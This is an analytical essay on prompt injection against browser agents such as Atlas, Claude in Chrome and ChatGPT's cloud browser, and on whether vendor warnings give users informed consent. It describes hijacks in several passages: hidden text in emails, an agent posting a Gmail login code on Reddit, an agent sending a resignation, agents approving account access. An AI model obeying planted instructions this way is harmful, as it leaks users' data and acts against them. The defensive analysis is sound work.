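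Li and colleagues describe an "Expert's Paradox", in which experts use their knowledge to judge the agent's work and, if it is good, stop wondering how the agent arrived at it. A programmer might check the logic of a suggested change line by line and never ask where the suggestion came from.

This is plausible, but the data support only the weaker claim that expertise didn't help. The percentages imply that professionals became suspicious in 44 of 357 tasks (12 percent) and everyone else in 84 of 552 (15 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the programming and medical tasks, so the professionals may have faced harder attacks on average.

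People who had rated themselves confident at spotting AI problems noticed attacks about as often as people who hadn't, and those who said they regularly double-checked AI output did no better than those who said they seldom did. But people who reported earlier bad experiences with AI, or weren't sure whether they'd had any, noticed 9.5 percent of attacks, compared with 5.0 percent for people who had never had a problem.

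### More trust after a warning

Many participants who missed the attacks said at the end that they trusted AI systems more than before, especially those who had seen the reminder or the alert. An IT professional who had noticed nothing said the alert made them more aware of threats and "improved my overall sense of safety". Another participant praised the system for its "thoughtful safeguards".

These participants missed the attack and came away more willing to rely on agents like the one that had worked against them. Their reaction is understandable because the product seemed to be monitoring for danger and, as far as they could tell, nothing had gone wrong. Warnings may make a product feel safer even though they are there because it can be attacked. Some extra trust would be justified if the alerts were good at catching attacks and people acted on them.

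Without an unwarned group, the researchers can't separate the effect of the warnings on trust from the effect of three tasks that seemed to go smoothly. They also measured trust only with a survey question. The sample questionnaire in the paper includes a statement that the agent's output was manipulated, and the question about trust comes in a later survey. If the other questionnaires followed the same pattern, people reported more trust shortly after learning about an attack they had missed, which makes their answers even odder.

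Li and colleagues report that people with the alert found the experience the most pleasant, and infer that users see such interruptions as protection and don't mind them. But the high score, 4.59 out of 5, comes from the people who missed the attack. Those who noticed it scored the experience 3.96. People can enjoy an alert and still disregard it, so the high score isn't evidence that the alert protected them.

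The experiment didn't test vendors' launch posts, which differ from alerts. But OpenAI put its warning about Atlas directly after a list of safeguards, and the combination may have reassured some readers.

### Noticing an attack is not understanding a risk

The experiment mostly measures whether people notice an attack while they are working, but informed consent depends on whether they understood the risk before they accepted it. A person could read Anthropic's whole safety page, explain it accurately, and still miss an attack hidden in white text in an email. Similarly, patients who agree to an operation need to know that wounds can become infected, but not how to diagnose an infection.

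The low detection rates indicate whether users can step in once a task has started. They don't show that users failed to understand what they were agreeing to. The share of participants who noticed the disclaimer, 24 percent, is more relevant to consent at the outset. The other 76 percent can't have learned anything from it, though some may already have known about the risk. The researchers didn't ask participants what the disclaimer meant, so it is unknown how many of the 24 percent understood it.

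Li and colleagues infer that people know when a task is risky but don't act any more safely. Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3 percent of the time. But in the sample questionnaire, participants rate the attack immediately after learning about the manipulation. If the medical questionnaire did the same, the rating shows how serious people thought the attack was once they had heard about it, and is little evidence of what they were thinking while they read the patient's report.

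### Warnings in ordinary browsers

Browsers warned people about dangerous pages long before they had agents. In early laboratory studies, conducted between 2006 and 2009, more than half of participants typically clicked past the warnings.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied how people responded to browser warnings at home and at work. They used data on more than 25 million warnings from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage statistics. Most people turned back when they saw a warning about malicious software or phishing (sites that trick people into giving up passwords). Firefox users clicked past 7 percent of the malicious software warnings and 9 percent of the phishing warnings, while Chrome users clicked past 23 and 18 percent.

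The laboratory setting seems to explain part of the difference. In one of the earlier studies, more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Li and colleagues' participants were also working for pay on invented data, and people using their own inboxes might be more alert.

A general warning about browser agents is unlikely to work as well as the warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Those browsers check pages against a list of known dangerous sites, and nearly every match is correct. Their warning fills the screen at the moment of danger, and the user can heed it by leaving one page. OpenAI's launch warning for Atlas covered every page and email the agent might ever read, so a user could fully heed it only by not using the agent.

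The alert in Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to a browser warning, but the researchers had planted the attacks themselves and knew what to look for, whereas a vendor has to detect an attack before it can warn the user. Browsers block a page outright when an attack is certain and show warnings only when it might be a false alarm. Agent vendors could do the same. An attack that the vendor failed to detect would then produce no alert, and a user who had come to rely on alerts might assume that all was well.

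Akhawe and Felt also point out that a click past a warning is ambiguous. The person may not have read or understood the warning, or may have understood it and decided that the risk was small. The same is true of a person who installs a browser agent after its vendor has warned them. For browsers, there is some evidence about which is more common. Chrome also warns users when it can't verify a site's identity certificate, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection or that the site's owner has set it up badly. Chrome users clicked past 70 percent of these certificate warnings, and nearly half of those who did so had decided within a second and a half, which is hardly enough time to weigh the risk. The people who turned back generally took longer.

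Very few users looked for more information about the warnings they saw. Chrome users pressed the "Help me understand" button on 1.6 percent of certificate warnings, and none of the Firefox users in the data opened the technical details. Akhawe and Felt advise designers not to hide anything important behind such a link. Atlas's launch post did roughly what they advise against when it sent readers to a system card for the details.

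Technical skill didn't make people more careful in this study either. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked past 35 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and the researchers inferred skill only from the choice of software. But the result is a second reason to doubt that expertise protects people, and it comes from a much larger dataset than Li and colleagues had.

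### Safer behaviour without understanding

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the redesign, which was meant to help people understand the threat or, failing that, to get them to turn back. The team cut the jargon and lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade. They also made the button for going back bright blue and moved the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

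In a trial, 31 percent of people turned back at the old warning, 32 percent when it had new text, and 58 percent when it had both new text and a new layout, so almost all of the improvement came from the layout. After Google released the redesign to everyone, the rate rose from 37 to 62 percent and stayed there for months.

The new warning text barely improved understanding. The researchers showed people the text of a warning and asked whether ignoring it while checking their email might let a hacker read the email, which was the correct answer, or put malicious software on the computer. With the old text 38 percent chose correctly, and with the new text 49 percent did, about the rate expected from guessing. When asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's site, 18 percent gave the right answer, bank statements, with either version. Most people thought everything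 on the list of answers was at risk, including the documents on their own computer.

Felt and colleagues call this a failure at their main goal. They had followed the published advice on writing warnings and found that it conflicts, because a text can't easily be brief, simple and specific at once. Vendors of browser agents have the same difficulty with a more complicated danger. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label is only two words long, so users can understand the danger only from whatever explanation appears next to it.

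This result matters for consent because a vendor that copied Chrome's layout would probably reduce harm, but the users who still went ahead would understand the risk no better than before. Three years later, *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) still described understanding as an unsolved problem. The researchers surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings, to find out why they heeded or ignored them.

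### What happens when warnings repeat

Warnings may become less effective over several days because people pay less attention to things they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) used brain scans and eye tracking to study habituation over a five-day work week and found that it persisted throughout. People habituated substantially less to warnings that changed their appearance each time than to conventional ones, and this difference lasted all five days.

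Akhawe and Felt saw signs of the same thing in the field. Chrome users clicked past the most common type of certificate error more often (82 percent of the time) and more quickly than any other type. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt argue that repeating a warning to someone who believes it is mistaken makes the browser seem less trustworthy and doesn't improve security.

Participants in Li and colleagues' study used their agents for less than an hour. A reminder appeared beside every response, and people learn to ignore reminders like that, so its effect would probably shrink over a few weeks of daily use. The researchers call for longer studies of how vigilance declines. People see a launch warning at most once, so they can't get tired of it, but they may have forgotten it by the time they connect their email.

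### What users believe about the risk

Users may know about the danger from other sources, such as the news or friends. A few researchers have asked them about it, mostly in small studies. These studies more often covered computer-use agents, which work across a whole machine, than browser agents alone.

For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who were familiar with products such as OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and Manus. All had degrees and 14 were men. Many had no clear idea what data the agent collected or where it went. They worried mainly that the company behind the agent might keep their screenshots, train its models on them or sell them, but one participant described an attacker gaining control of the browser and sending email from the user's account.

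That is close to what vendors warn about, but it was a side issue in these conversations because the interviewers were asking about data practices. Even so, a person who is worried about the vendor may read a warning about "data theft" and think of the vendor rather than an outside attacker. The precautions also differ, since choosing a reputable company helps against misuse by the vendor but does much less against malicious instructions in a stranger's comment on a web page.

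Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, a computer-use agent that users install themselves and extend with add-ons called skills. Some had used it or a similar agent, and others had only considered it. Twelve knew that skills could be risky but couldn't say concretely what a skill could do. One participant wasn't sure whether a skill ran code or just gave the agent instructions. Several had thought about their documents but forgotten about their browser and its saved logins.

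Many participants had also thought of the agent as an advanced chatbot and underestimated how much it would do without asking. "I was assuming it would kind of stop and ask me a lot," one said. Some changed their minds during the interview after hearing the interviewer's examples, which suggests that a few concrete cases can help users understand the danger better than the word "risk" alone. OpenAI's old help page described such a case, a restaurant search that ends in a stolen reset code, and explained the danger better than the shorter pages that replaced it.

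A warning would have reached many of these people too late to affect their choice. Fourteen of the 16 had come to agents through pressure, urgency or other people's influence, and hadn't begun by considering security. One said they started because they felt they would be left behind. Some planned to have a more technical friend install the agent, so the friend would see any warning shown during installation. Participants most wanted a record, after the task, of what the agent had opened and changed, so that they could decide whether to undo something. Peng and Li built a prototype that provides this record, and report that it helped people reconstruct the agent's actions and spot risky ones.

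Some users understand the risk much better. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses posts by OpenClaw users, including 2,425 about limiting what the agent could reach. The most common theme in those posts, found in 30 percent of them, was exposure to risk, by which the writers meant the access they had granted, not harm they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another ran the agent on a rented server to keep it away from their files. These users had worked out for themselves that the worst case depends on what the agent can reach, a point that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also makes in its advice. But people who write about their security settings online are not typical users, and the posts can't show how many others think this way.

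None of these researchers showed users a vendor's actual warning and asked what it meant. Felt and colleagues did that for certificate warnings, using a few multiple-choice questions that people answered to get past paywalls on news and other sites. Before publishing a help page, OpenAI or Anthropic could similarly ask readers whether an attack can start on a site they trust, or whether they would see it happening. If half chose the wrong answer, the vendor would know to rewrite the page.

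## What can a warned user do about the risk?

A user who understands a warning can limit what the agent can access, watch what it does, or decline to use it. Consent means more when the user can actually do these things, because someone who can neither reduce nor avoid a risk has little choice. But people are poor at noticing hijacks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants missed most of the attacks even with an alert that interrupted them. The most valuable measures are therefore those that work even if the user doesn't notice an attack.

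### Keeping accounts out of reach

Atlas users could run the agent in logged-out mode. According to OpenAI, the agent then used none of the browser's existing cookies (small files that let a site recognise a signed-in user) and couldn't access the user's accounts without specific approval. A hijacked agent could still recommend the wrong apartment or pass on anything the user had typed into the request. But it couldn't read the user's inbox, and this protection didn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

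Logged-out mode disappeared with Atlas, but users can get a similar effect in the products that replaced it. The cloud browser keeps its own cookies, and OpenAI says it doesn't use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins of the user's own browser. The built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app is separate too. Both are logged out until the user signs in to something. The Codex extension works in the user's signed-in Chrome, so OpenAI recommends the built-in browser for public pages that need no sign-in. Claude in Chrome also uses existing logins, so Anthropic suggests running it in a separate browser profile that has its own cookies and passwords and no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

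The separation weakens as the user signs in to sites. If someone signs in to a utility account in the cloud browser to compare plans, ChatGPT stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears that site's data. If ChatGPT opens an apartment listing containing an attack a week later, it may still be signed in to the utility account. Clearing the data takes a few clicks in the settings, but the user has to remember to do it and then sign in again next time.

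Vendors have also tried to keep passwords away from the model. In the cloud browser, a second model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and users then type their passwords into a form that the main model can't see. The password manager 1Password can fill in logins for Claude in a similar way. This prevents a hijacked agent from giving away the password, but the agent is still logged in to the account, so an attacker who controls the agent can read and send messages.

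### Site permissions and narrow instructions

The cloud browser asks before it opens a new website, unless the user has chosen a looser setting. In the middle setting, ChatGPT reviews the address and asks only if the address seems unsafe. Users can also allow or block sites, and Codex keeps similar lists. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says users can approve one action or a whole site from then on. Even on an approved site, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

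These permissions limit where a hijacked agent can go. If a planted email sends the agent to an attacker's page, the agent has to ask the user before opening the unfamiliar address, and the user can refuse. But permission to use a website also exposes the agent to whatever attackers have written there. An agent allowed into Gmail, for example, can read every message that strangers have sent the user. In Brave's attack on Comet, the agent read a login code in Gmail and posted it on Reddit, and many users would readily have approved both sites.

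Anthropic also blocks some categories of site for everyone, such as adult sites and known sources of pirated content, and says it has probably missed some. These blocks may keep Claude away from some hostile pages, but not from a hostile email. Anthropic's block on financial sites, which it dropped after the pilot, did more to protect people's money.

Both companies tell users to give specific instructions. OpenAI warns that "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for planted text to mislead the agent. Almost anything an attacker asks for could pass as part of such a broad task. But a narrow request doesn't take any abilities away from the agent. In OpenAI's own demonstration, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, and the agent resigned on their behalf.

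### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strongest protection is an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI launched it on February 13, 2026, for organisations such as companies, schools and hospitals, and began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, on June 4. To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs the agent to follow a planted instruction and then send the data somewhere the attacker can get it. Lockdown Mode is meant to stop the second step.

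OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting restricts. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. It can't fetch images from the web or download files to analyse. Code written in Canvas, its workspace for documents and programs, can't connect to the network. Agent mode is off, and so is deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources. On personal accounts, the setting also restricts connected apps and makes ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features unavailable. Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing work as before.

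Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". He has long warned about what he calls the lethal trifecta, a system that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents data theft. Lockdown Mode removes most of the ways to send information out, and the restriction holds whatever the model has been tricked into attempting, so the user doesn't have to spot the attack. David C recommends this kind of safeguard, which constrains the system's actions without relying on a language model's judgement.

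Lockdown Mode, however, protects users of a browser agent by switching the agent off, so they can keep using ChatGPT but not the agent. OpenAI explains that it disables some features entirely because it can't give strong guarantees of data safety for them.

The setting also has gaps. A prompt injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort ChatGPT's answer, and OpenAI says data might still escape through connected apps or new techniques. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, so users shouldn't assume it restricts the Codex extension in their signed-in Chrome. The help page says agent mode is off, but it doesn't mention the cloud browser, which now does much the same job. The ban on live browsing suggests that the cloud browser is off too, but the help page should say so explicitly.

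OpenAI wrote in February that Lockdown Mode "is not necessary for most users". It intended the setting for a small group of very security-conscious people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. This advice is reasonable if attackers mostly pick prominent targets, but mass emails can reach ordinary people too. A user who follows the advice and leaves the setting off is relying on an OpenAI estimate of the danger that the user hasn't seen.

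People who do turn it on can turn it off for a single chat. They will be most tempted to do so when they want the agent to act in one of their accounts.

### Watching the agent

Watch Mode required the user to supervise ChatGPT agent on certain sites. Atlas similarly paused on sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching. A user who was watching might have seen the agent open a payment form unrelated to the task and stopped it. On sites that OpenAI hadn't classed as sensitive, the agent could keep working without the user watching.

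Supervision also uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. A person could probably pay a bill in the few minutes it takes to watch an agent pay it. OpenAI has since moved away from supervision. Its help page for the cloud browser doesn't mention Watch Mode and presents unattended tasks as a benefit. Users can still follow the task in the conversation or take control of the browser, but if they leave, they depend on ChatGPT to stop and ask them at the right moments.

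### What a confirmation can show

The cloud browser asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment, even on websites the user has approved. For connected apps, OpenAI says ChatGPT may show a card that describes the app and the proposed action. Depending on the action, the user may be able to refuse it, approve it once, approve future low-risk actions as well, or always allow it.

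Reviewing an action before approving it works well when the action is plainly wrong. If ChatGPT had asked its user to approve sending a resignation letter to the chief executive, the user would almost certainly have refused. Review works less well when the attacker changes a detail of something the user did ask for. If an attacker changes the delivery address on an order for earbuds, the approval request protects the buyer only if it includes the address and the buyer reads it.

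A confirmation also shows what the agent is about to do but not why, so the user can't tell whether the action came from their own request or from a sentence planted on a page. Leaks are especially hard to catch because private information can leave through an action that looks ordinary, like filling in a form. The product may skip confirmation for such a routine action, or its request may name the action without revealing that a stranger will receive the information. Checking afterwards isn't reliable either, since some hijacks leave no trace in the agent's final reply.

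Asking about everything would close some of these gaps, but a user who has approved forty harmless clicks is unlikely to study the forty-first.

Other online services show an approval screen when an outside app requests access to someone's account, which is supposed to ensure that the account holder agrees. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, found that browser agents could be led to approve such requests themselves, although the user's task never mentioned access. An explicit instruction that only the user's task could authorise access wasn't a dependable defence, since 7 of 10 attacks on one model still succeeded.

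Hossen got much better results by having the service compare each request with what the user had authorised before the task began. The service rejected the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs and still allowed the requests users had asked for. The tests used an open-source agent on a server Hossen controlled, so they don't show how often Claude in Chrome or ChatGPT would make the same mistake. They suggest that the service granting access is a good place for the check, but users can't add it there themselves.

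### Anthropic's automated screening

In the 2025 pilot, Claude asked users for permission before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. By August 2026 it had stopped making most of these requests, because the new side panel starts in "Automatically approve" mode.

According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, a separate check has replaced the questions. Before Claude submits a form, sends a message or does anything else consequential, the check compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. After a block, according to Anthropic's permissions guide, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. If it keeps running into blocks, it goes back to asking about every step.

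This check reduces risk because it works while the user is doing something else and compares the action with the request, which a tired person clicking through approvals may not do. In Anthropic's own tests, no browser attacks succeeded against recent models with this mode on, which is encouraging. But unlike a fixed rule, the check can misjudge an action. Anthropic is also inconsistent about which actions it covers. The guide says it reviews every action, while the August post mentions only consequential ones. The difference matters if data can leak through a step that doesn't look consequential.

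The check can also be only as precise as the request. A message to an unknown address could fit "deal with my inbox" but not "summarise today's email". Specific instructions are probably more useful with this kind of screening than without it.

Anthropic still leaves much of the judgment to the user. It says in its guide that "no mode replaces your judgment", and that for tasks involving money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, people should stay close and review Claude's work or consider switching to "Manually approve". Users therefore have to decide in advance which tasks are dangerous. They can do that when the danger comes from the task itself, as with a bank transfer, but hijacks are harder to anticipate because many of the published attacks began with a request for a summary, which few people would think of as risky. A third mode, "Skip all approvals", removes both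 the questions and the automatic checking. Anthropic reserves it for cases where the user completely trusts everything involved in the task, but nobody can have that trust when the task involves reading the open web.

The new panel lacks a safeguard that the classic panel has. In the classic panel's manual mode, Claude writes a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. The user can change the plan before approving it, and Claude has to ask before departing from it. This is close to consent with a definite scope, because the user agrees in advance to something specific. In the new panel's manual mode, Claude skips the plan and asks about each action as it comes up. Users therefore see many small steps in manual mode and hardly any in automatic mode, and neither mode shows them the whole task at once.

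The written rules are also confusing. The guide says Claude may never make purchases, in any mode. The August post says Claude asks before making one, and the safety page says users are responsible for the purchases it makes. A user can't tell whether a hijacked Claude could spend their money. The guide also prohibits "Completing instructions from emails or web content", but this is what a prompt injection gets an agent to do, so the prohibition describes the goal of Anthropic's defences and doesn't add another defence.

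When Anthropic announced the pilot, Willison wrote that he didn't think it was reasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about these risks. Automated screening partly meets his objection by making the routine decisions for users. They still have to decide which tasks are safe to hand over and notice when something gets past the screening.

### Doing without the agent

People who decline to use a browser agent mostly lose time. OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to request quotes from businesses, track a package, find an appointment at the motor vehicle office or reconcile invoices. Anthropic describes someone who needs invoices from several suppliers' websites for a budget spreadsheet. People can do all of this by hand in an ordinary browser. The loss is trivial for someone who books two flights a year, but a bookkeeper might lose hours every month, and someone whose disability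 makes web forms difficult could lose more than time.

Users can also give the agent only part of a task. For example, a logged-out agent can compare flights, and the user can then sign in and pay without it. This keeps much of the benefit, because searching often takes longer than paying. OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job. An app usually allows fewer actions than a browser, but the emails and files the agent reads through it can still contain planted instructions.

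People who don't want an agent can still use an ordinary browser. Claude in Chrome and the Codex extension are both add-ons, so Chrome users can avoid them by not installing them. When OpenAI retired Atlas, it gave instructions for moving bookmarks to Chrome. Refusing is harder in ChatGPT Work, where ChatGPT can start the cloud browser without the user selecting it. Someone who asks for help with a restaurant booking may find that they have started a browser agent. Under the default setting, ChatGPT asks for permission to open the first website, so they can still refuse if they understand what they are refusing.

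Some browsers, such as Comet, have a built-in agent. Ignoring an agent isn't always enough to avoid the risk. Koi Security's attack on Claude's extension and Forever Security's attacks on five products worked even when nobody had asked the AI to do anything. Vendors have fixed some of these flaws, but a person who has decided against using an agent is better off removing it than leaving it idle.

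### What security agencies and analysts advise

Government agencies are more cautious than the vendors. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), published with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, says organisations should use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping tasks that aren't worth doing. OpenAI's suggestion to use the cloud browser to update records in accounting software is hard to reconcile with this advice.

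The guidance includes a hypothetical purchasing agent with wide access to a company's finances and email. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent did everything, which delays detection. A private user who checks their sent mail or order history after a hijack has the same problem, since the entries are in their own name.

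In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C advises security professionals to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain, and to be wary of products that claim to stop it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't search the rest of the inbox. Browser agents generally keep the user's full access no matter who wrote the text they are reading.

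The NCSC published further advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent. It advises them to first ask how much autonomy the task needs. For riskier uses, it recommends running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the task requires, and blocking network connections by default where possible. The NCSC counts signed-in sessions as part of the damage an agent could do. It also wants a named person to be responsible for the agent and able to halt it immediately. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

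Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, went further in December 2025 by telling companies to block AI browsers for the time being. In 2026 it has emphasised managing agents. *Gartner SRM 2026 Signals a Cybersecurity Shift From Prevention to Resilience* (Freestone, 2026) reports that the firm's security conference put AI agent governance near the centre of security strategy. Gartner's advice on browsers may still stand, since a company can block AI browsers while it learns to govern other agents.

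All of this advice is for organisations. A private user could reasonably apply the rule about low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but would have to come across it in a document written for government and industry.

### What companies can control

Administrators also get controls that private users don't.

| | Company administrator | Private user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting Claude in Chrome | Off by default on Enterprise plans until the administrator turns it on | Installs it; the new side panel starts in "Automatically approve" |
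| Sites Claude may open | Can restrict it to an approved list | Approves sites as they come up and can revoke approval |
| Health data | Where the organisation has enabled US health-privacy settings, Claude opens no site until an owner allows it | Anthropic advises against it |
| Lockdown Mode | Assigns it by role, and a workspace owner has to lift it | Turns it on in settings and can turn it off for one chat |
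| Apps in Lockdown Mode | Chooses which apps and actions to allow | OpenAI blocks access that conflicts with the setting |

An approved list of sites is a strong protection because it works even if no one is watching during an attack. If a company lets Claude open only its invoicing system and two suppliers' sites, a planted instruction to visit an attacker's page fails. An employee in a hurry can't lift the restriction. Private users, however, set their own rules and may be tempted to break them. They can block individual sites in the cloud browser, but they have to think of the dangerous ones first.

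Administrators also get better explanations. OpenAI advises them not to let an app post or change anything in Lockdown Mode unless they are confident that an attacker couldn't see the result. Administrators can learn from this advice how stolen data gets out, which ordinary users can't learn from their shorter warnings. But private users have a simpler arrangement for apps in Lockdown Mode, because OpenAI applies the restrictions for them. An administrator who chooses badly can leave a risky app switched on.

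Companies don't always get the records they need to investigate a hijack. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave business customers logs of conversations but not of the agent's individual actions, so a security team could read what an employee asked for but couldn't see what the agent clicked.

A home user can run the agent in a separate browser profile, signed in only to the accounts a task needs. This is the closest home equivalent to a company's approved list. It takes a few minutes to set up and still works when the user stops paying attention. Someone who runs the agent in their everyday browser, while signed in to their email and bank, relies entirely on the vendor's defences and their own vigilance.

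## Does using an agent after a warning count as consent?

Someone who reads a warning, connects her email anyway and lets the agent work has clearly agreed to something, but how much is less clear. She may have accepted only that a hijack could happen to her. The vendor might hope she has also given up any complaint against it for selling an agent that strangers can take over.

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, describe consent as setting aside, in controlled and specific ways, obligations that other people would otherwise have. A surgeon has a duty not to cut people open, for example, and a patient lifts that duty for one operation. If this account is right, "did the user consent to prompt injection?" is too vague to answer without asking which obligations the user lifted and whose they were.

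### What a user might be agreeing to

At a minimum, a user who consents by using the agent after a warning accepts that it may be hijacked and that she may have to live with the damage, such as strangers reading her private emails. Excusing the vendor would also require her to give up any complaint that it should have protected her better, and excusing the attacker would require her to release them from the ordinary duty not to steal from her.

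*Assumption of Risk* (Sugarman, 1997) uses a nose job to distinguish running a risk from excusing the person who creates it. The surgeon tells her patient there is always a chance that she will operate carelessly and leave his face distorted. He says he trusts her and will take the chance, and then her hand slips. The patient knowingly ran that physical risk, but he can still sue her for malpractice because he never agreed not to.

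Sugarman then changes the story so that the surgeon says about one patient in a hundred comes out looking far worse, that carelessness isn't the cause, and that surgeons don't yet know how to prevent it. The patient takes the chance again, and if he is unlucky he has no claim. He says much the same thing in both versions, but they differ in whether the surgeon did her job properly.

Vendors describe prompt injection as a problem that nobody in the field has solved, which is true of the underlying weakness in language models. But some hijacks do more damage than they need to because of a vendor's design choices, such as letting the agent read across origins. Those are closer to a surgeon's slip than to a complication that no surgeon can prevent. The user clicks "continue" in either case, so her click can't settle whether the vendor has an excuse.

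Vendors don't claim that users excuse the attacker, but people come close to claiming this when they say that a victim knew what she was getting into. Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, imagines that someone opens a window to air a stuffy room, knowing that burglars exist, and a burglar climbs in. It would be absurd to say that he may now stay because she knowingly made it possible for him to enter. Thomson also writes that nobody has a right to use your kidneys unless you give him that right. Likewise, a user who knows that someone may break into her inbox has not thereby given him a right to use it.

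### Accepting a risk without knowing the details

The case for consent is that people accept other risks without knowing exactly how the harm will happen. Anthropic compares prompt injection with phishing, a risk everyone with an email account runs without knowing what the next fake message will say. A rugby player accepts the risk of concussion without knowing which tackle will cause it. A user who knows that text in an email may make the agent act against her interests seems to be in the same position.

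Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, tests this kind of argument on a harder case, a novice scuba diver who doesn't know that deep water puts pressure on the body. She seems unable to accept the dangers of pressure because she doesn't know they exist. Dougherty answers that people can know roughly how big a danger is without understanding its nature. A doctor who can't make a patient understand an operation's side effects can still convey that minor ones are very likely. A patient who wants to go ahead on that basis can take responsibility for not understanding the rest.

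A user doesn't have to understand tokens or the same-origin policy before she can accept the risk of a hijack, which helps the vendors. Bromwich and Millum (2013) likewise hold that consent can be valid even if the person hasn't understood everything that the other side ought to tell her. Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. For example, hardly anyone would read a document that listed every attack a vendor had seen.

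But Dougherty's patient knows roughly how likely the harm is, and users of browser agents mostly don't. Dougherty doesn't think people can take responsibility for ignorance of that kind. In one of his cases, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a collapsed shelter and offers, by gestures, to pull them out. The refugee gives a thumbs-up. Pulling the refugee out carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis and there are other options, but the two share no language, so the medic can't explain any of this. Dougherty concludes that the thumbs-up isn't valid consent, because nobody can accept a major risk without knowing that it exists and how large it is.

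A warned user is better off than the refugee because she at least knows that there is a risk. Knowing its "rough size" can't mean knowing a percentage, since hardly anyone could put a number on their chance of falling for phishing. "Unlikely on any given day, but possibly very serious" may be enough, and a careful reader of Anthropic's safety page could come away with that impression. A critic might object to where the impression of "unlikely" comes from. People have a feel for phishing because they have seen hundreds of attempts in their own inboxes and heard from friends who fell for one, but their feel for hijacks comes from the vendor or from sessions that seemed to go well.

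### The freedom to take a risk

When OpenAI introduced the Elevated Risk label, it argued for letting users decide, partly because AI products can be more helpful when people connect them to their apps and the web. It described Lockdown Mode as a setting for people willing to give up some functions for stricter protection when it extended the mode to personal accounts. On this view, people will reasonably differ on whether to accept that trade, and a company shouldn't make the choice for them.

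American product law gives weight to the same idea. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that can sometimes prevail over safety. People have a right to buy dangerous products, and public policy favours a wide range of options, including some that are cheaper and less safe. For someone whose disability makes web forms difficult, a browser agent may be worth considerable risk. OpenAI says the problem will probably never be fully solved, so she may never get to use an agent if she has to wait for one that nobody can hijack.

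Demanding too much understanding can also be disrespectful. PRIM&R, an American research ethics organisation, describes an argument to this effect by the philosophers Miller and Wertheimer. In one of their cases, a trial randomly assigns patients to one of two standard treatments for depression, which have similar risks and benefits. The researchers have explained the trial clearly. A patient who still misunderstands it loses little by taking part, so turning her away would barely protect her. The same reasoning applies to an agent that compares flights while logged out. It applies poorly to an agent with access to someone's email, because a misunderstanding there can seriously harm the user.

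People can be free to use a product while its maker still has duties to them. People are free to fly, for example, but airlines still have to maintain their planes. OpenAI's argument is a good reason to let vendors offer browser agents and let adults use them, but OpenAI would need a separate argument to show that users have excused the vendor from those duties.

The range of options also matters to consent. Sugarman points out that someone who buys a small, light car can't complain merely because the same maker sells a heavier and safer one, since society wants both on sale, if only because they differ in price. Users of browser agents have fewer options. OpenAI's most protective setting switches the agent off, so someone who wants help inside her email account can't pay more, or accept a slower agent, to get one that is immune to hijacking.

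### Keeping attacks secret

Publishing a working attack would show other people how to carry it out, so a general warning may be the most a responsible company can say until there is a fix. If so, it seems unfair to fault the company for leaving out the details.
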